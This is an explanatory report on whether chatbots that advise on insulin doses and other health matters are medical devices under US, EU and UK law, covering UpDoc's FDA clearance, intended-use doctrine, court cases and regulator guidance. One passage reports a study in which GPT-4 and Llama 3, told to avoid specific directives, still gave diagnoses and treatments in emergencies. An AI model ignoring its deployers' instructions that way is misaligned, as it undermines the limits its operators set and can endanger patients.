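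Other safeguards would limit the damage from some errors. According to the FDA's clearance documents (2025), UpDoc restricts each adjustment to 20% of the dose unless the clinician chooses another limit. For someone taking 40 units, the default limit would be 8 units. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, UpDoc locks and tells her to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions prompt a review by the clinician.

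#### What UpDoc had to prove

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an existing prescription system that also calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. The company compared the two products and submitted evidence from software, cybersecurity and usability testing. In the usability tests, clinicians who treat diabetes and patients with varying experience of technology carried out the important tasks. The FDA concluded that both groups could use the device without errors that would compromise safety.

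The company reports in its summary that "No clinical testing was performed." The FDA accepted the application without a trial because UpDoc had the same intended use as d-Nav and, based on the test evidence, raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. This is reasonable for the dosing software, which carries out a clinician's instructions in a similar way to d-Nav. It is less reassuring for the conversation, because UpDoc lets patients enter data by talking instead of using a keypad, as they do with d-Nav.

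The clearance also includes a change control plan, which lets the company make specified changes to UpDoc without a new FDA submission. It may support new insulin products, add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and introduce carbohydrate counting and corrections for glucose before meals. These last two features would bring UpDoc closer to the calculations in example 28. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly, and no unit conversion errors are allowed. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for a dose has no comparable guarantee that it won't confuse mg/dL with mmol/L.

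Fifteen days before UpDoc's announcement, the Congressional Research Service reported that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI. If UpDoc's account of its product is correct, the Service overlooked the December clearance. The mistake is understandable, because a search of the FDA's documents for a language model would not have found one.

### The trial that came first

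A randomised trial tested UpDoc's basic idea, but not the product that the FDA cleared. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports on 32 adults with type 2 diabetes, recruited from four Stanford clinics, who needed to start basal insulin or change their dose. Half received an Amazon smart speaker with a custom voice assistant, and the other half had their insulin adjusted by their usual clinician.

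Each day, the voice assistant asked about recent doses and fasting glucose, then used a protocol chosen by the patient's clinician to tell the patient what to take. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people using it (81%) had reached their glucose goal, compared with 4 of the 16 receiving usual care (25%). The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the assistant, while fewer than half of the usual-care group reached it during the 56-day trial.

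The most likely explanation is that the assistant adjusted doses much more often. Its users received an average of 7.3 automatic changes, compared with 1.6 for people in usual care, who mostly had to wait for an appointment. The voice group had 11 episodes of mild low blood sugar and the usual-care group had 10, with no severe episodes in either. That is encouraging, but 16 people over eight weeks are too few to rule out a rare serious error.

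The size of the benefit is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 21 to 91 percentage points. Average glucose rose in the usual-care group, which could have made the assistant look better than it would against more attentive care. Patients reported most of the data themselves and knew which treatment they were receiving. Nayak and colleagues did not compare the assistant with an app that used the same dosing rules without a voice, so the trial can't show how much the conversation contributed.

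UpDoc describes this as a trial "led by its founders", and its chief executive, Sharif Vakili, co-wrote the paper. But the trial ended in December 2022, and the company was formed three months later, according to DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). The assistant in the trial ran on Amazon's Alexa and followed only fixed rules, whereas UpDoc says its product uses large language models to talk to patients. The trial is good early evidence that people can safely follow a clinician's insulin plan with frequent automated help, but it didn't test how reliably a language model records what they report.

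## Does a general chatbot have a medical intended use under US law?

UpDoc is plainly a medical device because its maker sells it to adjust insulin. OpenAI offers ChatGPT's health features without FDA clearance and describes them as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Under US law, such a statement is evidence of intended use, which regulators can weigh against everything else the company has said and done.

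### How regulators work out what a product is for

eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), section 801.4 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from labels, advertisements and other statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. They don't have to accept the company's own account of its intent. The circumstances can include the company knowing that people use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises.

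A desk lamp is not a medical device, but the same lamp becomes one if a shop advertises it as a treatment for winter depression. In its explanation of the current rule (Federal Register, 2021), the FDA cites a 1963 case in which a Michigan court held that honey was a drug because its seller promoted it as a cure for various diseases. The same test of intent applies to devices.

A product can also count as a device even when its maker denies any medical purpose. In 1992 a court in Puerto Rico found that latex gloves were devices, although their manufacturer said it did not intend them for medical procedures. Its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use, and the cornstarch on them was a type used only with medical gloves. In a later case about synthetic drugs labelled as incense, the judge told the jury to decide what "a reasonable person would conclude" the seller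 intended, using all the relevant information.

### Knowing how people use a product

The FDA amended section 801.4 in 2021, adding "design or composition" to the list of evidence of intended use. Under the amended rule, regulators can't conclude that a company intends a new use for its device solely because it knows that health care providers use or prescribe the device that way. This protects makers when doctors use an authorised device for an unapproved purpose, which doctors may generally do.

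The protection applies only when health care providers use devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from review. ChatGPT is neither authorised nor exempted, and the people asking it about their tablets are mostly patients. A footnote in the Federal Register confirms that the FDA's position excludes products that aren't already legally on the market for at least one medical use.

The law firm Mintz (2023) read the protection more broadly, arguing that the FDA couldn't regulate a chatbot as a device merely because the company knew that people used it for medical advice, unless the company promoted or encouraged that use. The wording of the rule doesn't support an exemption that broad. But Mintz could still be right that the FDA couldn't regulate such a chatbot, because a product that falls outside the protection doesn't automatically become a device. A maker of kitchen scales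 may know that people with diabetes weigh their pasta on them before taking insulin, but few people would conclude that it intends to treat diabetes. The FDA can count a company's knowledge as evidence of intended use, but it usually needs other evidence as well.

### The evidence about ChatGPT

The answer could differ between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because it depends on what each company has said and built. ChatGPT has the fullest public record.

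Courts have rejected disclaimers such as "not for human consumption" on synthetic marijuana and "for research only" on products containing the active ingredient in Viagra. Those labels were shams, since buyers had little reason to want the products except to use them in the ways the labels ruled out. People also use ChatGPT to write emails and computer code, so a disclaimer of medical use could be sincere. Law360 reported in November 2025 that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited using its products for medical advice. Two months later, OpenAI weakened that disclaimer by launching ChatGPT Health and inviting users to connect their medical records.

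OpenAI promotes the health features fairly cautiously, mostly as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments. But it has also published stories of Rich Kaplan using the chatbot to check his medicines for interactions and Ayrin Santoso using it to judge an emergency. By presenting these uses as successes, the company tells customers that its product can do such things. This is stronger evidence of intended use than anything regulators could infer from customers' behaviour.

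A product's name can suggest a medical intended use. The FDA's example is "CardioCalm", which implies an effect on the heart. "Health" is much vaguer, and plenty of magazines and gyms use the word, so including it in a name adds little evidence of a medical intended use.

Health in ChatGPT can read hospital records and keep a list of the user's conditions and medicines. These functions are good evidence of a health purpose, because OpenAI built them for health and can't explain them as side effects of a general writing tool. Some of what they do, such as explaining a record, may still fall outside device law or be something the FDA chooses not to regulate.

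**Medical training and testing.** OpenAI's work on HealthBench suggests that it wants ChatGPT to answer medical questions well. Regulators should be careful with this evidence, because if safety work counted as proof of medical intent, a company could improve its legal position by letting its medical answers get worse. Similarly, when a drug company sends doctors extra safety warnings about an unapproved use, the FDA doesn't treat those warnings as evidence that the company intends the use. Publicising a result in which the model beats physicians is different, because that is a claim about the product.

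OpenAI knows from its own usage figures how many people ask ChatGPT about health. The glove maker's only customer bought gloves solely for medical use, whereas health accounts for a small share of ChatGPT messages. But the FDA judges each function separately, so that small share wouldn't protect a function OpenAI had built for medical use. It is less clear whether answering a typed question about insulin counts as a separate function, because the same software also answers questions about Roman history.

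Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether instructions could stop a language model from giving device-like answers. They told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to support a health professional's judgement without giving specific directives, especially in urgent cases. They then presented five emergencies, including sepsis and a stroke, five times each. GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in all 25 of its responses, and Llama 3 did so in 13. Neither model broke the instructions in its final answers to questions about routine preventive care.

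Both models are now old, but the study shows that a written instruction may not stop a chatbot from acting like a device. The study is weaker evidence of intent, because an answer that someone tried to prevent may not be one the maker wanted. Weissman and colleagues also note that decision support intended for patients counts as a device regardless of its output. The FDA reads the law the same way, but someone still has to show that OpenAI intends ChatGPT for that use.

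### The argument that health chatbots are already devices

In the May 2026 article *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Quincy Martin, a student fellow there, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, argued that OpenAI was already selling an unregulated device. The article is about ChatGPT Health, the separate space that OpenAI has since replaced.

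Martin and Peile start from the rule that one medical function is enough to bring a product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle. OpenAI's disclaimer alone can't determine the intended use, because the FDA can also consider design, distribution and the company's knowledge of actual use. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor. Unlike a medical website such as WebMD, it answers using their own records. If it lacks guardrails against such use, they write, the omission is "an intentional feature of the product's design". They conclude that its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms.

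Most of this argument follows the FDA's own reading of the law, but missing guardrails are weak evidence of intent. A company can foresee a use and leave it possible without wanting it. The same reasoning would make a spreadsheet a device, since someone with diabetes can build an insulin calculator in one and its maker has surely never tried to prevent that.

The FDA does give guardrails some weight. When a company submits software for review, the agency might not examine a medical function that the company has locked, and the company must get any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. This gives Martin and Peile some support, since it shows that blocking a function can matter legally. But there the company has built a specific medical function and knows what it is locking, whereas ChatGPT calculates an insulin dose with the same general abilities it uses to split a restaurant bill.

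Courts have inferred intent from circumstances when little else could explain the sale. In one case, people sold unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert, where everyone knew what the gas was for without being told. Hundreds of millions of people have non-medical reasons to use ChatGPT, but such a reason is much harder to find for keeping a list of someone's diagnoses and prescriptions.

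Martin and Peile would have a better argument if they relied on what OpenAI built and published instead of what it left out. The medicine list and the story about checking interactions both point to the same use, and citing them doesn't require treating foreseeability as intent. That argument would cover less of ChatGPT, because it applies best to uses OpenAI has designed for or promoted.

### The argument that a chatbot is a general tool

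Jesse Atkins, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* (2023), didn't expect the FDA ever to regulate ChatGPT, because medicine is not its intended use. He accepted that the agency would oversee a similar product sold to clinicians for diagnosis or treatment. His view made good sense in 2023, but it predates the patient stories and the connections to medical records.

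In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion document for an advisory committee, the FDA noted that foundation models, the underlying systems that developers adapt for many products, are not "generally intended for use as a device". This appears to help OpenAI, but it doesn't settle the status of ChatGPT, which is one of those products. The document also says that chatbots used to diagnose or treat mental health conditions may meet the device definition. It acknowledges that regulators may have difficulty confirming the limits of a product's intended use when the product can take on new and varied tasks.

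A general chatbot is much like a search engine when a patient asks it what creatinine is. The FDA doesn't treat a search engine as a device, even though it returns pages about ibuprofen and heart failure to anyone who asks and its owner knows that patients use it this way. The comparison is weaker when a patient enters her own results and asks whether to stop taking a tablet, because the chatbot then writes a recommendation for her, while a search engine finds pages written for a general audience. The review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar shift, from something like a health textbook to a tool that may influence clinical decisions.

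In the Bloomberg Law article, Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, made a different comparison, to home genetic tests such as 23andMe's. Some people argued that these tests were only an information service, but the FDA decided that it could regulate them. Sharkey thinks the agency was right and that its authority is broad. The precedent shows that calling a product "information" isn't a complete defence. It is less useful for general chatbots, because 23andMe's kit had no use other than testing the customer's DNA.

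OpenAI could also cite the honey case. The FDA accepts that a seller's claims may matter more when a product has no physical effect of its own, and text on a screen has none until somebody acts on it. A court might therefore want clear evidence that OpenAI promotes medical use. Some companies go further and argue that only promotional claims can prove intent. The FDA rejects this, citing decades of lower-court rulings. The Supreme Court declined to resolve the issue in a tobacco case in 2000, although four dissenting justices agreed with the agency.

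Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* also argues that device regulation could make cheap help more expensive, because a device maker pays a registration fee of $11,423 a year on top of testing and paperwork costs. The article is mainly about mental health chatbots, which it says offer general coping skills and don't tailor medical interventions. That defence wouldn't fit a general chatbot that reads a patient's records and recommends a change of medicine. The cost is a good reason for Congress or the FDA to be careful, but it doesn't change what a product is for.

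#### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to regulate speech, but the FDA says in the Federal Register that it uses a company's speech only as evidence of what the product is for, much as a prosecutor can use a defendant's words to prove intent. Several courts have accepted this argument, including a federal appeals court in 2019. The FDA also argues that its review of medical products would pass the usual test for commercial speech, because it serves a substantial public health interest and is suitably tailored to it.

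This is a good answer if OpenAI objects to regulators quoting its advertisements, but it doesn't deal with a product whose output is language. The government couldn't normally require an author to get approval before publishing a book about insulin, and OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's explanation deserves the same protection. But a bolus calculator's output is also information on a screen, and the FDA has regulated such calculators for years. A court would probably be more willing to allow regulation of a dose calculated for one patient than of a general explanation. No court has settled where an ordinary chatbot conversation falls between the two.

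### How strong is the case?

The evidence supports different answers for different uses. These answers are judgements about the statute, not predictions of what the FDA will enforce.

| Product or use | Case that it is a device | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A language model supplied to other developers | Weak | Its maker doesn't sell it for a particular medical use |
| An ordinary chatbot explaining a disease | Weak | It resembles a reference book |
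| An ordinary chatbot calculating an insulin dose on request | Moderate | The answer is medical, but the maker hasn't built or promoted a dosing function |
| Health in ChatGPT explaining test results | Moderate | OpenAI promotes this use, but it may need little or no regulation |
| Health in ChatGPT checking the user's medicines | Fairly strong | The feature stores a medicine list, and OpenAI has publicised this kind of use |

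A company that builds an insulin coach on someone else's language model would have a harder time than OpenAI arguing that its product has no medical intended use. Regulators would look at the company's own claims and product design, so the underlying model's general purpose wouldn't help it.

### What the FDA has done

#### The WHOOP letter

In July 2025 the FDA applied section 801.4 strictly to a fitness band. WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights feature gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure, which the company described as wellness information. The FDA's warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), replied that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The agency cited the feature's colour-coded gauge, WHOOP's own statements, and people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It also found that the disclaimers didn't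 outweigh the design.

If the FDA applied this reasoning to chatbots, an insulin dose would be easier to classify as medical than a blood pressure reading. A healthy person may be curious about her blood pressure, but a mealtime insulin dose has no use except in treating diabetes. But WHOOP built a feature specifically to produce the reading, whereas a chatbot produces a dose when someone asks for one. The FDA's reasoning is also very broad. Body weight is closely associated with monitoring heart failure, but that shouldn't make every bathroom scale a medical device.

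In January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance, and by late June it had closed the case after WHOOP modified the feature and its labelling. In the closing letter, reprinted by SGB Media, the agency writes that it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements for the modified product. It doesn't state that the feature is no longer a device, and the letter applies only to that version, so WHOOP can't rely on it for later changes.

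#### "We're not going to outrun that lion"

The FDA has been much more lenient toward general chatbots. On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, FDA commissioner Marty Makary spoke on Fox Business about the agency's new guidance. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes him as saying of products that only provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion". He added that the FDA wouldn't shut a product down over one inaccurate result but would guard against "major safety concerns".

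Makary was more cautious about wearables that claim to be "medical grade", because he didn't want people changing their medicines based on an estimate. For devices that make no such claim, he preferred to "let the market decide", according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Limits Regulations on Non-Medical Grade Wearable Fitness Devices* (2026). That distinction doesn't work well for chatbots, because a patient can change her medicines based on a chatbot's answer even if its maker has never called it medical grade.

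Makary went further in March, saying in Healthcare Brew's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary talks the ‘AI revolution’ at the agency* (2026) that society had decided to accept the risk of ChatGPT occasionally giving inaccurate medical information. He gave this as a reason for tolerating risk while the technology develops, but made no legal argument that ChatGPT falls outside the device definition. An interview doesn't change the statute or bind the next commissioner. By August, Makary had left the post, and the law firm Knobbe Martens was referring to Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner.

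#### The August discussion paper

On 18 August FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, one approach in the paper would evaluate the final product that users see rather than the foundation model alone. Under this approach, a company whose chatbot counted as a device couldn't avoid review by arguing that the underlying model is general-purpose. But the paper is about products that are already devices, so it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is one. The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper proposes no change in policy and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

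Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. One comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asks the agency not to use "device" for tools that don't meet the statutory definition. That is correct, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT meets the definition, which OpenAI and its critics dispute.

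By early December there was no public record of an FDA warning letter or other enforcement action against the maker of a general chatbot. Law360 reported in mid-2026 that courts had not yet dealt extensively with whether a chatbot is a medical device or a wellness product.

General chatbots may fall under device law even though the FDA hasn't acted against them. Martin and Peile argue that the agency should be obliged to act against ChatGPT Health, but the Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts generally can't review the FDA's decisions not to enforce. Patients are therefore unlikely to be able to force the agency to regulate a chatbot, even if it meets the definition of a device. Chatbot makers also have no guarantee that the FDA will continue not to act. WHOOP has a letter identifying the product that the FDA won't act against, but OpenAI has no comparable public letter for ChatGPT.

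## Where do the European Union and the United Kingdom draw the line?

European device law depends even more than American law on what the manufacturer says a product is for. The EU test is based mainly on the manufacturer's documents and advertising, while US regulators can also consider the product's design and what the seller knows about its customers. A company that consistently presents its chatbot as a general assistant therefore has a better defence in the EU than in the US. The UK uses a similar test, although its regulator has begun to pay more attention to design and what users would reasonably expect.

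### What the EU regulation covers

The European Union's main law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. Article 2(1) defines a medical device as an article, expressly including software, that the manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose, such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, treatment or alleviation of disease. The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion for decision support aimed at professionals, so software that recommends a treatment can be a device whether a doctor or a patient uses it.

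Article 2(12) defines the intended purpose as the use described on the label, in the instructions, in "promotional or sales materials or statements", and in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical evidence for its device. The company that makes a general chatbot doesn't treat it as a device and so writes no clinical evaluation. Its intended purpose therefore has to be determined from the product's terms, help pages and marketing.

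Under Recital 19, part of the explanatory text that precedes the regulation's articles, general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in a healthcare setting, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The recital is easy to apply to a hospital's word processor but harder to apply to a chatbot, which can produce the medical content itself. The people drafting the regulation in the mid-2010s had little reason to consider that possibility.

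National regulators have agreed on more detailed advice in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), known as MDCG 2019-11. The Group is made up of member state representatives, and its guidance isn't legally binding. The European Commission announced the current version on 17 June 2025 in *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). Sobande's *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025) found no substantive changes in this version, although it now refers to AI.

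Under the guidance, a "simple search" that retrieves information is not a device. A search that processes ordinary language is no longer simple if it contributes to a medical purpose. This makes it harder for a chatbot's maker to compare its product to a search engine, but only once somebody has established the medical purpose. The guidance also states that the risk of harm to patients "is not a criterion" for deciding whether software is a device, so a chatbot doesn't become one because it gives people with diabetes dangerous insulin doses.

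### The Snitem judgment

In case C-329/16, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a French requirement that software that helps doctors prescribe medicines pass a national certification procedure. Snitem, the French medical technology trade association, and Philips France had challenged the requirement (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, 2017). If the software was a medical device and already carried the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, France could not demand a second certificate.

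The court sided with the companies. Garnier's *Why the EU Considers Prescription Support Software a Medical Device* explains that such software is a device if one of its functions uses a particular patient's data, for example to detect contraindications and drug interactions. According to Agence Europe's *Court says medical prescription support software are medical devices*, the software doesn't have to act directly on the body, but the manufacturer must intend it for a specifically medical purpose. The court also accepted that a product can contain both device and non-device modules, and that only the device modules need the CE mark.

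Snitem was the court's first decision on when stand-alone software qualifies as a device, as Minssen, Mimler and Mak discuss in *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*. The court applied an older directive, but under the current regulation the basic test is still whether the manufacturer intends the software for a medical purpose.

A general chatbot can check for drug interactions using a patient's data, as the French software in Snitem did. For example, someone with heart failure can type in her medicines and ask whether ibuprofen is safe with them. But nobody in Snitem disputed that the makers had designed the software for prescribing. The judgment is therefore strong authority on what counts as a medical function, but much weaker authority for finding a medical purpose that the maker denies.

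### Rule 11 and the risk classes

The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 in Annex VIII sets the class of most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions that may cause death or irreversible harm to health | III |
| Informs decisions that may cause serious harm to health or lead to surgery | IIb |
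| Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Monitors the body's processes | IIa, or IIb if changes in vital signs could be immediately dangerous |
| Anything else | I |

RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* explains that a software device's class depends on how much weight its information carries in a decision and how serious the patient's situation is. The risk of harm therefore largely determines how strictly the law treats software once it qualifies as a device, although it plays no part in deciding whether the software qualifies.

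The biggest practical difference is between class I and the higher classes. Makers of ordinary class I software declare their own compliance. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess the maker's quality system and technical documents before the product can go on sale. Because Rule 11 puts nearly all decision software in class IIa or higher, companies selling software that gives treatment advice can rarely declare their own compliance.

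National courts can read the rule broadly too. In 2024 a Hamburg appeal court considered an app that passed patients' skin photographs and questionnaire answers to dermatologists. Its maker had placed it in class I. The court held that it belonged in at least class IIa, even though a dermatologist made the diagnosis.

### One insulin question, asked twice

Suppose the woman in the earlier dose calculation asks how much insulin to take for her 60 g meal, first in an app sold for choosing mealtime doses and then in a general chatbot. Both use the same language model and give the same answer.

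| Step | Insulin-advice app | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What its maker says it is for | Choosing insulin doses | Help with any task, not diagnosis or treatment |
| Article 2(1) | A device, because dosing is treatment | Probably not a device |
| Rule 11 | Class IIb or III | Doesn't apply |
| Check before sale | Assessment by a notified body | No medical check |
| After sale | The maker must monitor safety and report serious incidents | No duties under device law |

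The app's class isn't entirely certain. An insulin overdose can kill, so a literal reading of the rule points to class III. The maker could argue that the app belongs in class IIb because a mealtime error more often causes severe but reversible low blood sugar. Either way, a notified body must assess it. If the app also controlled a pump, it would resemble one of the guidance's examples, software that measures glucose, calculates the insulin dose and makes the pump deliver it.

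The woman sees the same answer in both cases, and a dose 3 units too high would do her the same harm. The law treats the products differently because only one company offered to dose her insulin. A reasonable argument for this is that a company that invites people to rely on its product for treatment should have to prove that they can. But the woman may trust the chatbot just as much, and she gets none of the protection.

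The chatbot's regulatory status would change if its maker ran an advertisement showing it calculating an insulin dose, even if the code stayed the same.

### How far a disclaimer goes

A 2012 Court of Justice ruling gives the best support for the view that general chatbots are not medical devices. BioSemi sold a system for recording electrical activity in the brain and said it was not for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that the system still needed certification as a medical device. The court held that equipment for investigating the body's processes is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The system's capabilities did not settle the question, even though it looks much more medical than a chatbot.

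Article 2(12) doesn't mention how a company distributes its product or what it knows about its users. OpenAI's figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about health would therefore matter less under EU law than under US law, unless the company used them in its marketing.

A disclaimer is much weaker if the company's advertising contradicts it, because the definition of a device's intended purpose includes promotional statements. OpenAI's story about Rich Kaplan's medicine check describes almost exactly the function that made the French software a device, and is probably the best evidence a European regulator could use against ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that one American customer's story doesn't define a product that hundreds of millions of people use for other things, or that the story wasn't addressed to European customers. Both replies have some merit, and no European court has considered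 them.

Courts may also reject a description that makes no sense. When the BioSemi dispute returned to Germany in 2013, the Federal Court of Justice followed the European ruling but left room to disregard a manufacturer's arbitrary denial of a medical purpose. A product whose only realistic use was calculating insulin doses would be a good candidate for that exception, but a general chatbot would not, since its maker has an honest reason for calling it general.

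Both German cases were disputes between competitors. A company that has paid for certification has a motive to sue a rival that hasn't, so the first European judgment on a health chatbot may well result from a lawsuit by the maker of a regulated diabetes app, without any regulator taking part.

### How the AI Act fits in

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI that is already regulated as a product. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs third-party assessment. An AI insulin app in class IIb meets both conditions, so its maker will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep records and allow human oversight.

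These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products such as medical devices, and the earlier one to uses the Act lists separately, including systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare. That entry could matter for a chatbot that assesses whether vomiting at a glucose of 300 mg/dL can wait until morning. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, so a disclaimer helps the company here as well.

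Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must document how they built and tested a model, publish a summary of its training data and give information to companies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These rules do not require anyone to check whether a model prompts the user for active insulin before suggesting a correction dose.

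The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health. If a model gave the same dangerous advice to millions of patients, the Commission could argue that the model's developer should have assessed that risk. The Act doesn't contain a simple requirement to test medical answers, which would be easier to enforce.

#### The proposed revision

In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation (European Commission, 2025). The proposal would move some software into lower risk classes. It would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties no longer apply to them directly, leaving them mainly under device law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before the proposal can become law, so the current Rule 11 still applies.

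The proposal would mostly help companies that accept their software is a device. A cheaper route to certification might persuade some developers to offer a properly assessed insulin assistant in Europe, which would help patients. The proposal wouldn't extend regulation to a general chatbot, since its explanatory memorandum still describes a device as something used for a medical purpose.

### The United Kingdom

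The UK's device regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Great Britain has its own device regulations, which date from 2002 and have since been amended, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's. The British regulations also define a device's intended purpose by its labelling, instructions and promotional materials.

In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the MHRA says that a general-purpose language model is "unlikely" to be a medical device if its developer doesn't claim that it can be used for a medical purpose. A model is probably a device if it was developed, adapted or directed towards medical purposes, or if its developer makes medical claims for it.

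The MHRA also warned that device makers may struggle to use models built by others. A device maker needs records of how its software was developed, and the language model's developer may not have them or may not share them. The agency gives no exemption for this. A small company building an insulin coach therefore has to account for a model it didn't make, while the model's owner can offer a general chatbot running on the same model without producing those records for the MHRA.

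#### What the regulator now thinks of disclaimers

The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, guidance published on 29 July 2026, covers software that listens to consultations and writes notes for doctors. Many of these products run on general language models, so the guidance's reasoning is relevant to chatbots, although the agency didn't write it for them.

In one pair of examples, marketing determines whether software is a medical device. Software that summarises a consultation for the doctor to check is not a device, but identical software is a device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". In another example, a product is a device despite its maker's disclaimer because it has an "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses and its sales material promotes that feature.

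The MHRA doesn't accept a general disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. Misuse by customers and unexpected outputs don't by themselves give a product a new purpose, which helps general chatbots. But the agency expects manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation, which brings the British approach closer to the American one. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* also notes that the agency expects manufacturers to design products to limit foreseeable misuse, even if the products have no medical purpose.

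A reasonable user of ordinary ChatGPT probably expects it to answer a question about potassium, but it is less clear whether she expects a medical service. It would be much harder to say that she shouldn't expect one from a feature that holds her diagnoses, prescriptions and test results.

British law is also more lenient than Rule 11 towards some software that qualifies as a medical device. It still uses the older European classification rules, which put devices that allow direct diagnosis in class IIa and many others in class I. For a product aimed at the public, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough for class IIa. An app that only calculated insulin doses would be harder to classify, because it helps treat a known illness rather than diagnose one. In *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*, Taylor Wessing expects new legislation to move AI software out of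 class I.

#### The blood test problem

In February 2026 the MHRA brought together regulators, clinicians, companies and patient representatives to discuss where the line should fall. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their views, which are not the agency's policy. One participant, the digital healthcare company Numan, sells an AI health coach called Nu as a wellness tool. It wanted to know whether explaining customers' own blood test results would make Nu a medical device. The delegates thought Nu might become one if it interpreted a person's medical data or claimed to manage a condition.

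A British patient can already upload the same blood test to a general chatbot and get an explanation. A company that sells a general assistant mostly doesn't have to worry about where regulators draw the line, but Numan does because it sells healthcare.

Delegates also considered the wording of an answer. They felt that "You have this disease" was likely to make a product a device, but that "You may have this disease" left the decision to the user. This is a poor test because a frightened patient may act the same way on either sentence, and a developer could avoid regulation by adding "may" to every diagnosis. The delegates' other suggestion was that a product's actual functions and risks should decide its status, whatever its disclaimer says. This would protect patients better, but it would require a change in the law because the present definition starts from the manufacturer's purpose.

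The workshop's boldest recommendation was that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice, so that patients rely on regulated sources. Delegates had noticed that when a regulated product refuses to answer a question, users can ask a general chatbot instead. That is a weakness in the system, though companies with regulated products also stand to gain customers from the recommendation. "Medical advice" is also a broad term, and a ban that covered explanations of creatinine would remove one of the uses with the most favourable evidence.

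#### The National Commission

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which the MHRA set up to advise the government, published its recommendations on 10 September. Its central conclusion, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), is that regulation should be more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system. The commission also wants an updated definition of a medical device, a remedy for the "known limitations" of letting manufacturers declare their own software class I, and fines for manufacturers that break the law, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

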